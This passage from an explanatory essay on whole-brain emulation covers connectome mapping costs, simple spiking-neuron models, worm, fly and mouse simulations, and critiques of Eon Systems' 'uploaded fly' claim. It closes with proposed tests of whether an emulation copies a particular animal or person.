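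Only 7% of the conference group and 12% of the memory specialists responded, and those interested in brain preservation may have been more likely to respond. Two of the three authors work for organisations involved in preserving brains. All the probabilities assume a perfect procedure, which the man with ALS did not get.

### What a wiring map costs

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for its 302 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, faster electron microscopes and automatic tracing have cut the cost per neuron to roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. Researchers have completed several maps of the adult fruit fly, which modellers already use. Mammals are harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes, so each one takes more proofreading.

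In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse brain, with its 70 million neurons. Imaging would need 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and would cost $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. In the Asimov Press essay, Maximilian Schons argues that about $100 million and five years could now be enough. Proofreading makes up at least 96% of Wellcome's total, but eliminating it entirely would still leave more than $100 million in imaging, so Schons needs both to become cheaper. He relies on three techniques:

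- Expansion microscopy replaces electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues expanded human tissue 15 to 18 times, so the method works on human samples, but they used slices 70 micrometres thick and imaged only small parts of them.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the nonprofit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. If the software loses a fibre, it can find the next piece by colour. The barcodes have to be delivered into the brain tissue so that the neurons light up, and Schons does not claim that anyone has barcoded a whole mouse brain.
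- PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google Research released in 2025, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, which would take 7.4 million hours at that rate. Finishing in five years would require about 170 such operations running day and night.

Schons's figure is therefore a forecast of what the three techniques could do together at a far larger scale than in these demonstrations. It comes to $1.43 per neuron, about one-seventieth of the zebrafish price.

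### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,600 times the volume, assuming a human brain of 1.3 litres. Proofreading costs probably depend on both neuron count and volume, while imaging costs and the amount of data depend mostly on volume. The table multiplies the mouse estimates by each ratio and does not allow for better technology.

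| | Mouse | Human, by neurons | Human, by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at Schons's rate | $100 million | $123 billion | $260 billion |
| Cost at Wellcome's rate | $7.2–21.3 billion | $9–26 trillion | $19–55 trillion |
| Electron microscopes, for five years | 20 | 25,000 | 52,000 |
| Image data | 500 petabytes | 610,000 petabytes | 1.3 million petabytes |

At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at Schons's rate, scanning one person would be a very large national project. The price per neuron fell by a factor of 165 between the worm and the zebrafish, and it could keep falling. The first human scan would presumably cost far more than later ones.

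The images would also take up about 160,000 times as much storage as the 8 petabytes estimated earlier for a running emulation. Most of the images show the insides of cells, which a simple model would reduce to a few numbers per synapse. A laboratory could delete the images as it went, but then it could not correct the tracing or add a feature that later turned out to matter.

### What electron microscopy leaves out

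An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet but very little of the chemistry there. Zanichelli and colleagues list four gaps: the transmitter a neuron releases, the receptors on the receiving side, the locations of ion channels, and the marker proteins that identify the type of cell. Receptors and channels help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires, and a model needs numbers for both.

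Expansion microscopy can supply some of this information because it leaves many proteins in place for antibodies to label. In banked tissue, McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues labelled a structural protein in nerve fibres and a different protein on cell surfaces. A second antibody for the structural protein failed, and electron microscopy still gave them a sharper view of synapses. Labelling a few proteins in small samples falls far short of measuring every important receptor and channel across a brain. A label also shows only that a protein is present, not how strongly the synapse responds to a spike.

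### Recording what the living brain does

Some of the missing numbers can only come from recording neurons while they are active. Modellers adjust a model's settings until it fires as the recorded neurons did, then test it on recordings they didn't use to adjust it. They also need experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off, because many different settings can produce the same ordinary activity.

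Fine electrodes can record from several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active, now covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but the glow changes too slowly to separate spikes that come close together. Voltage imaging can show single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of 2025 nobody had recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at the same time. Researchers also rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same individual.

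This gap will probably widen as researchers map larger brains. A dead brain of any size can be sliced, given enough money, but a microscope can see only a limited depth into a living one. A million neurons is 1.4% of a mouse brain, and several thousand is less than a millionth of a human one. A person who wanted to be copied could not have most of their neurons recorded first, so the survey's 40% fits their situation better than its 62%. Researchers would have to infer what most of the neurons did from their shape, connections and molecules, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, said in May 2026 that a human emulation might need such inference even with far more computing power.

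## Turning a wiring map into a working brain model

After slicing, imaging and tracing a brain, a laboratory has a list of its neurons and a count of the synapses from each one to every other. A computer can't run this list as it stands. For each connection, the modeller needs to know whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell, how strongly, and how long the signal takes to arrive. Each neuron also needs a firing threshold, a speed at which its voltage drifts back to rest, and a rate at which it fires with no input. The list also leaves out neuromodulators.

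Modellers can estimate some of these values from the images. In the fruit fly, software can predict which transmitter a neuron releases, which usually determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits the cells it signals to. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength. Modellers have to take the other values from experiments on other animals, assume them, or adjust them until the model behaves as it should.

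### A neuron in two equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models that still produces spikes. It ignores the cell's shape and follows two numbers, the voltage v across the membrane and the input g that the cell is receiving, both in millivolts (mV). Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the brain of the fruit fly:

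dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

The first equation moves the voltage towards its resting level plus the cell's input at that moment, and T sets how slowly this happens. The second equation makes the input, g, fade at a rate set by τ. When a neuron fires, g in each cell it connects to jumps by the number of synapses between them times W, the effect of a single synapse. The jump is upward if the firing neuron is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. A cell whose voltage reaches the threshold fires, drops back to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

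In the fly model, the resting level is −52 mV, the threshold is −45 mV, T is 20 milliseconds, τ is 5 milliseconds and W is 0.275 mV. A spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the next cell.

Suppose an excitatory neuron A has 100 synapses onto neuron B. One spike from A raises B's input, g, by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. B's voltage starts to climb at 27.5/20, or about 1.4 mV per millisecond, but the input is already fading. The voltage peaks at −47.7 mV after about 9 milliseconds, and B does not fire. If A spikes again 5 milliseconds after the first spike, the effects add up and B fires about 3 milliseconds later. A would need 162 synapses onto B to make it fire with a single spike.

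To make a network, the modeller puts the synapse counts in a table, or matrix, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one. Here is one with an inhibitory neuron C added:

| | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (excitatory) | 0 | +100 | +300 |
| From B (excitatory) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From C (inhibitory) | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The program advances in small time steps. At each step it updates v and g for every neuron, finds those that have reached the threshold, and adds the numbers in their rows, multiplied by W, to the g of the receiving cells after the delay. When A fires twice in this network, B stays silent, which could not be predicted from the 100 synapses from A to B alone. A's first spike makes C fire within about 2 milliseconds, and C's spike reaches B just before A's second spike and cancels most of the second spike's effect.

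The fly's matrix has 127,400 rows and 127,400 columns, or about 16 billion cells. Nearly all are zero, so the program stores only the connections that exist. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of activity.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Laboratories have since mapped about ten more worms, covering both sexes and five stages of development, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. These maps have not led to a faithful emulation, because they leave out much of what a modeller needs.

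Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, to activate one neuron at a time while they recorded the others in the worm's head with calcium imaging. They covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs in the worm if each direction counts separately, and measured whether one neuron excites or inhibits the other, how strongly and how quickly.

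The signals differed from what the anatomy predicted. By repeating the tests in mutant worms, Randi and colleagues traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that act on cells away from their synapses. They propose that some of these chemicals, small protein fragments called neuropeptides, act similarly to ordinary transmitters. The effects were fast enough to shape the worm's activity from moment to moment, so a modeller can't treat them as a slow change of mood and add them later. The measured atlas also predicted the neurons' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

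An atlas like this gives modellers data to fit, but it is not an emulation. It records the effects of activating one neuron at a time, and the effect of activating fifty together may not be the sum of their separate effects.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the best worm models connected a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduced some basic behaviours. Other modellers have started from the anatomy and fitted the unknown values to recordings of neurons. These recordings are incomplete, since they cover about half of the worm's neurons, and most calcium imaging takes only 1 to 30 images per second. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models of several species on ten scales, no model did well on all ten. So a worm model that crawls convincingly may still simulate the neural activity incorrectly.

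### The fruit fly

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one of their model's parameters, W. They took the synapse counts from FlyWire, a map of an adult fly's brain, and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They gave every neuron the same threshold, T, τ and delay, taken from earlier work. They chose W so that driving the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart a fly extends to eat.

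The researchers used MN9's response to sugar to set W, so the strength of that response is not evidence for the model. But adjusting one number can't correct thousands of separate connections. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, only 1 of 100 shuffled models activated MN9, while the model with the real wiring did so every time.

They then switched neurons on and off in the model and compared the results with those from living flies. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and activating eight of them made MN9 fire. Five of the ten are necessary for the normal response to sugar in a living fly, and the model identified three of those.

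In a broader test, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis segment that MN9 controls.

| | Segment moved | Segment did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95%, but predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, and they identified 10 of the 14 cell types that produce movement.

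The model also made an unexpected prediction about taste neurons known as Ir94e, which earlier work had suggested attract flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 but could not fully block its response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues tested both predictions on living flies and confirmed them.

They tried the same method on antennal grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae after something disturbs them. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, which can trigger grooming. The first group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the second has 78. On those counts both should activate it, but in the model only the first did so strongly, and calcium imaging in living flies showed the same result. The second group may have less effect because, in the model, it also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1, much as C suppresses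 B in the small network above. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation in a fly.

They checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% were correct. Without the 106-type screen, where most answers were "no", 84% were correct. Raising or lowering W by 30% reduced the overall accuracy only to 88% or 85%, so some values may not need to be exact. Other assumptions mattered more. Glutamate, a common transmitter, can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the researchers assumed it always inhibits them. When they assumed the opposite, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

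Some of the model's errors may come from its simplifications. All the neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting an inhibitory neuron has no effect. That may be why the model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom can trigger feeding. The model also wrongly treated a cell type called Usnea as unimportant for feeding. When the researchers blocked a gene in the Usnea cells that neurons need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea works through the kind of chemical signal that Randi and colleagues found in worms and that the fly model leaves out.

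The model also leaves out gap junctions, hunger and other internal states, and the shapes of neurons. Its builders don't expect its firing rates to be accurate, so they rely on comparisons, such as whether adding a bitter taste lowers the response to sugar. It falls short of even a minimal emulation by the standard in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-wrote, because its neurons are single points and its synapses never change. It has no body, which developers of fly demonstrations in 2026 set out to supply.

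*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) keeps the measured wiring and uses deep learning to adjust the unknown properties of neurons and synapses until the network can detect visual motion. It then compares the activity of the model's neurons with recordings from real ones. Training can give different cell types different properties, which the single W in Shiu's model cannot.

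Training a model on a task adds many more free parameters, and Shiu and colleagues cite one such model with 734. The modeller must also know what the circuit is for. That is a reasonable requirement for a circuit that detects motion, but nobody could write down the task that a whole human brain performs.

The larval zebrafish may soon offer a better test than either animal. Researchers can record activity in about 80% of its brain with calcium imaging. They have also scanned its wiring several times, but are still proofreading the resulting maps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that early models based on partial wiring accurately predict activity in the circuit that controls its eye movements.

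### The mouse

In November 2025 the University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*, 86 connected regions. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of hundreds of compartments, which makes it far more detailed than the fly model. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher on the project, told GeekWire (2025) that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time.

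The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, not from a synapse-by-synapse map of one mouse's cortex, which doesn't exist. The connections between individual neurons are therefore plausible but not those of any particular mouse. The model also has no plasticity or neuromodulators, and only crude sensory input.

The team's summary on the website of Neulite, the program that ran the model, lists the model's size, detail and efficiency as the achievements but reports no comparison with recordings from a living mouse. Arkhipov told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and the Allen Institute calls it a proof of concept on its *Computational Modeling* page. The model demonstrates that a supercomputer can handle the calculations.

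Modellers have since built much larger simulations with even less information about the wiring. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They derived the large-scale connections from MRI scans, which can't show synapses. To save memory, their program can regenerate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, because a rule produced them in the first place. A real person's synapses would have to be stored, since no known rule generates them.

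The main source for real wiring in a mouse is MICrONS, a project that published its results in 2025. Its researchers recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with calcium imaging, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, about 0.2% of the brain by volume. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, although people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Together, the recordings and the map let researchers compare what a neuron responded to with what it was connected to, which neither allows alone.

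*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, built using MICrONS and a similar dataset. The researchers used the maps to work out how likely different types of neuron are to connect, then generated connections at those rates. They produced ten versions of a typical piece of cortex rather than a copy of one mouse's.

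They trained the model to match electrode recordings from mice that were watching moving stripes or a grey screen. Like Lappalainen and colleagues, they adjusted connection strengths automatically, but they trained on recorded activity because they doubted that any single task could describe what this part of the cortex does. Training took six and a half hours on one graphics processor. The trained model also responded realistically to photographs, which were not in its training data. The median similarity between its responses and the recorded ones was 0.65, compared with 0.24 before training.

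The model also predicted that one type of neuron deep in the cortex would respond less reliably to images than its neighbours. The MICrONS recordings matched this prediction. In the map, those neurons receive far fewer synapses, which may explain the difference. Although the model has less than 1% as many neurons as the Fugaku simulation, it provides better evidence because the researchers compared it with a living brain.

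### Different settings, the same activity

Another experiment by Ito and colleagues suggests that recordings alone may not be enough to fill in a brain's missing values. Their main model kept synapse strengths close to the range measured in mice. They then trained ten more models without this limit. The new ones matched the recordings about as well as the old ones, with median scores of 0.70 and 0.73 for peak firing rates, but their connections followed different rules. In one group of excitatory neurons, for example, cells that preferred the same direction of movement no longer had the strongest connections to each other.

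A three-neuron example shows how two different models can fit the same recordings. Suppose an excitatory neuron A and an inhibitory neuron C both connect to B, and A and C always fire together. In one model, A's spike raises B's synaptic input, g, by 40 mV and C's lowers it by 15 mV. In the other, A's raises it by 55 mV and C's lowers it by 30 mV. In both models, g rises by 25 mV. With the fly model's settings, B needs a jump of about 44 mV to fire, so it stays silent either way. Recording all three cells, even for a year, would not show which model is right.

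The researcher can tell the two models apart at once by using light to silence C. A's spike alone then raises g by 40 mV in the first model, which is still too little to make B fire, and by 55 mV in the second, which is enough.

Experiments that disturb neurons also help account for unrecorded cells. If an unrecorded neuron drives both neuron A and neuron B, they will tend to fire together, and a model fitted to the recordings may include a strong connection between them that doesn't exist. Activating A directly would show that B doesn't respond. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using this kind of experiment, with the wiring map as a starting point, to estimate how strongly each neuron in the fly affects the others. Its method gives reliable estimates even when some of the influences on a neuron go unrecorded.

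Disturbing one neuron at a time won't show what every neuron does. When Shiu and colleagues silenced single neurons in their fly model, the effect was usually largest when the sugar signal was weak. With a strong signal, other neurons could make up for the silenced one, so a researcher who tested only strong signals might conclude that it did nothing. To find out what such neurons do, experimenters would have to vary the signal or silence several cells together, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

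Two models can behave the same even if their connection strengths differ. The difference may not matter to someone studying how the visual cortex responds to stripes, but it could matter for copying a person, because long-term memories probably depend on those strengths. A model of a woman's brain could produce normal activity in every recording made of her and still have the wrong strengths, so it might not remember her sister's name. The recordings would show the error only if they included her trying to remember it.

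Researchers could not silence every neuron in a person's brain, one at a time, before copying it. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that experiments on small animals will yield a general rule for predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which modellers could then apply to mammals. Researchers would have to test such a rule on living human tissue before using it to copy a person.

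## Testing a claim that an animal or person has been uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), a post on X, chief executive Michael Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal". The virtual fly's brain is the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, which originally had no body. Philip Shiu now works at Eon, where his team added the body.

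### How the Eon fly works

The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team joined brain and body in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and imaginary dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
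2. The brain model, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads a few output neurons, which the team picked by hand, and turns their activity into simple commands. One type sets walking speed, two others set steering, another starts grooming, and MN9 starts feeding.
4. Controllers that had already learned to imitate a fly's movements carry out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

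In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry signals down from the brain, and about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn those signals into movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so its brain model can start a walk or a turn, but the controllers move the legs. Eon compares its few output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. An observer can learn a lot from these about where the car will go without modeling the engine. This is a sensible simplification, but the walking and grooming that impressed viewers came from the controllers, the part Eon compares to the engine.

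The video also shows a brain flickering beside the fly. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, this activity comes from Lappalainen and colleagues' separate model of the fly's visual system. Eon feeds that model's output into the main brain model but calls it somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

Eon's technical post lists limits in the brain model's link to the body, in addition to the model's lack of hunger and learning. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. Eon also warns that the result does not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

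Andregg makes a bolder claim in his post, giving the fly "91% behavior accuracy" without defining the term. The figure probably comes from Shiu and colleagues' tests of the brain model alone, in which case it doesn't measure the behaviour of the fly in the video. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, told The Verge (*No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026) that the company should have compared the virtual fly's behaviour with real data.

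### Whether uploading comes in degrees

The sharpest critics were people who want uploading to succeed. Hayworth, who checked Song's preserved brains and had advised Eon privately, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) that he told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He accused Eon of trying to steal a victory from the researchers who will one day earn it. Mindplex agreed that "uploaded" was overhype but thought the experiment and its early results were worth celebrating.

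Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, sees the simulated fly's ready-made body as the main problem. The body's controllers balance the fly and keep its steps regular whatever signals the brain model sends, so they can hide errors in the model. The foundation argues that even random signals could produce movement that looks like fly behaviour. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

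Zeleznikow-Johnston, the neuroscientist who led the survey on memory, objects to Eon's use of the word "upload" in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026). He argues that calling something an upload means claiming that it is the original fly in a new medium and can do everything that fly could do. He considers the engineering useful and says no fly neuroscientist would have objected if Eon had described it as a brain model and a body model joined in a loop.

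Andregg replied, in his interview with The Verge, that he doesn't see uploading as all or nothing and that there are "different levels" of upload. Zeleznikow-Johnston answers that, on this view, the model by Shiu and colleagues was already a partial upload before Eon used it, as was every other model that includes real brain wiring. The word "upload" would then no longer distinguish uploading from ordinary brain modelling.

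Andregg is right that accuracy comes in degrees, but a claim about degree needs a scale and a score. Eon gave only the unexplained 91%, though it said it was drafting a framework for measuring accuracy. His reply also doesn't address which fly Eon uploaded. As The Verge points out, the team combined data from several animals, so the model can't be even a rough copy of any single fly. Shiu himself told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

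### Would a short script produce the same video?

Zeleznikow-Johnston suggests replacing the whole connectome with a few rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The script would also need a steering rule, such as turning towards the side where the taste is stronger. He expects the video to look much the same.

If he is right, the video is almost no evidence about the brain model. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how likely each makes it:

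new odds = old odds × P(video | brain model works like a fly's) / P(video | script would do)

If both probabilities are close to 1, their ratio is too, and watching gives someone who doubted the claim no reason to doubt it less.

The wiring may still affect what the fly does. Shiu and colleagues' model almost never activated MN9 when its wiring was shuffled, so Eon's fly with shuffled wiring would probably walk up to the banana and not eat. The real wiring carries the signal from taste to mouth, but one line of script can do the same. Eon's fly would therefore probably pass the shuffling test, which checks whether the wiring matters to the model, but fail the script test, which checks whether the task is hard enough to need a brain.

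Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington published a related warning. They connected a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. This "digital sphinx" walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The team trained only the added network, not the worm's own connections. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might also produce a walking fly.

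The Transmitter reports that Eon also used this kind of training to join its parts, but Eon says it chose by hand the links to controllers that were trained separately. If Eon's description is right, the sphinx is a stronger objection to projects that train the link between brain and body than to Eon's.

### Flies that play video games

Such projects became popular in September 2026, when Google and Janelia released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that Eon's fly lacks. Within days, software engineers were training it to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

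In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program translates neural activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a learning signal, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). In a living fly, dopamine can change the strength of synapses. If the model's synapses are fixed, the stimulus only adds input, and the model learns nothing unless the developer adds a learning rule. The Mario video shows the character jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls. A script that held "forward" and sometimes pressed "jump" could probably do the same.

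Another video appeared to show a fly playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those he could examine did not complete the path from sensing to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration had said the program was overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it made little use of what the fly "saw". Other developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own values to suit the game. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in those projects.

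A program could learn to play one song whatever brain it is built on. *Sparse neural engagement in connectome-based reservoir computing networks* (McAllister, Wade and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method called reservoir computing, in which the main network stays fixed and only an output layer learns. At each beat, the output layer multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results to choose a move. If the song has 1,000 beats and the output layer reads 5,000 neurons, the developer can adjust 5,000 weights to get 1,000 sums right. A solution almost always exists, whether the network is a fly's, a worm's or random, as long as its activity varies enough from beat to beat and repeats exactly on each run. A timed list of moves would play the song just as well. The old weights don't work for a new song because it produces different activity in the network.

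The new map should still help modellers, because the nerve cord connects the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. Mineault calls the map a potential game changer for simulating a fly's body, but considers a full working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

### A test procedure

For a fair test, people who don't work for the builders should fix the emulation's settings and write down what would count as failure before anyone runs it. They can then run six kinds of test.

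| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the wiring, or replace it with a script | The replacement does as well as the emulation |
| Predict behaviour in situations the builders never tried | The predictions are no better than always giving the commonest answer |
| Compare internal activity with recordings from animals | The behaviour is right but the activity behind it is wrong |
| Damage or drug the emulation | It carries on where an animal would stop, or breaks down where an animal would cope |
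| Run it for a long time | Activity dies out or spreads without limit, or the emulation never learns anything |
| Look for one individual's traits and memories | Emulations of two differently trained animals behave alike |

In the first test, if the builders trained an output layer on the fly's connectome, the testers have to train a new one for the replacement wiring, with as much data and computing time as the original had. Otherwise, shuffling the connectome will ruin the performance simply because the old layer no longer fits. The digital sphinx walked because Brunton's team trained its output network for the worm's connectome.

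Tests in untried situations should put behaviours in conflict. For example, testers could drop dust on the simulated fly while a dark shape grows overhead, then compare its response with that of living flies. Tests can also use predictions about single cells. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a connectome-based model of grooming that predicted the effect of activating one type of inhibitory neuron. When experimenters activated these neurons in living flies, the flies stopped grooming almost at once. A prediction like this is better evidence than a video because the answer wasn't built into a controller.

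The fly's internal compass is a good place to compare an emulation's activity with a real fly's. A ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing, and the active spot moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation could walk to a banana without any such spot. Carboncopies also wants testers to compare activity while the fly is doing nothing. The model by Shiu and colleagues would fail that comparison because it is silent at rest.

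*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists further measures, including how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced and which cells fire together. It warns that long time steps in the program can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Testers can check for this by rerunning the emulation with shorter steps.

Simulating damage or drugs in an upload can expose features that its builders left out. One reader of Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay argued that brains probably tolerate small errors, since artificial neural networks still work after engineers remove connections or add noise. Another replied that this holds only when the errors are independent. If a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, each wrong by a random 10% or so, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1%. If every input is 10% too strong,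 the total is 10% too high. A missing chemical signal can likewise affect many inputs in the same way, and the error may not show until something, such as a dose of LSD, acts on that signal. The first reader answered that testers could catch many such errors cheaply by comparing the model with a small group of neurons in a dish. That would work for effects that show up in a few cells, but not for those that depend on the whole brain.

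Long runs matter because Eon's loop repeats 5.76 million times in a simulated day, and small errors may build up. A model whose synapses never change can easily stay stable, so the emulation also has to learn without erasing old memories or pushing its activity out of control.

A generic fly model could pass all five of these tests, since flies' brains are wired very much alike. To find out whether an emulation copies one particular fly, experimenters could train pairs of flies, teaching the two flies in each pair to avoid different smells. They would then scan the brains and give the builders the scans without saying which fly learned what. With ten pairs, the chance of getting every pair right by guessing is 1 in 1,024. Eon hasn't reported such a test.

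### Testing a copy of a person

For a human, private memories can replace the trained smells. Suppose a woman named Ruth plans to have her brain preserved and copied. She writes 400 four-option multiple-choice questions about events she has never recorded or discussed, such as what she was thinking about when she missed her stop on the way to an exam. She answers them all, and a notary seals the questions and answers so the builders can't see them.

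A month later, Ruth answers a random 200 of the questions again. She gives the same answer to 172 of them, or 86%, so we shouldn't expect a copy to agree with her more often than that. The notary saves the other 200 questions for the emulation because Ruth hasn't rehearsed her answers to them a second time. If technicians preserve her brain that week, the emulation, like Ruth at her retest, will have had about a month to forget her first answers.

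The test also needs a rival that has never had access to her brain. A second team builds the best model of Ruth it can from her messages, public records and long interviews with her. Asked the emulation's 200 questions, this model matches her on 76, or 38%, which is better than the 25% expected by chance because some answers fit her character. The emulation matches her on 148, or 74%. Its score is

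(74 − 38) / (86 − 38) = 36 / 48 = 75%

The score would be 0 if scanning her brain added nothing to what the rival could guess, and 100% if the emulation agreed with Ruth as often as she agrees with herself. Dividing 74 by 86 would give a higher figure, 86%, but on that measure the rival would get 44% without any data from her brain. With only 200 questions, the emulation's true score could be anywhere from about 62% to 88%, even if the other two percentages were exact.

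The testers should also look at which answers were wrong. Linssen and Koene point out that synapses missed in tracing could erase or distort memories. If most of the 52 mismatches concern the last two years of Ruth's life, the copy may have lost her recent memories while keeping older ones. An emulation that says it can't remember is less worrying than one that confidently invents an answer. If Ruth misremembers an event, a faithful copy should misremember it in the same way. In Linssen and Koene's example, the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia.

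Memories are only part of a person, so Linssen and Koene propose adding standard psychological tests of attention, planning, language, social understanding and other abilities. In the Stroop test, for instance, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red". The testers would check whether conflicting words slow the emulation as much as they slowed Ruth. Linssen and Koene suggest running the first tests soon after the emulation starts, before its new circumstances have had much time to change it. Some of the animal tests would be harder to justify on a human emulation, because switching off parts of it to see what stops working could injure a person.

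Even if the emulation matched all 200 of Ruth's answers, it could be wrong about up to roughly 1.5% of similar memories that nobody asked about. Ruth chose the questions, so they also miss anything she couldn't put into words or didn't think to ask. Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient for judging how faithful an emulation is.

None of these tests could confirm that Ruth's copy is conscious, however many questions the testers asked. The same is true of the fly, though Andregg told The Verge that his team thinks it is conscious in a limited sense. The tests also could not settle whether the copy is Ruth. If the builders ran the same program on two computers, both copies would get a perfect score, and each would expect to go home to Ruth's husband.

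## What a digital person would need to have a human psychology

A scan captures what a person's brain had stored when they died. A copy made from that scan could match all the person's answers on a test, yet forget the test within hours if it couldn't form new lasting memories. To go on having a human psychology, the copy would also need the processes that keep changing a brain, and the signals a brain receives from a body and from other people.

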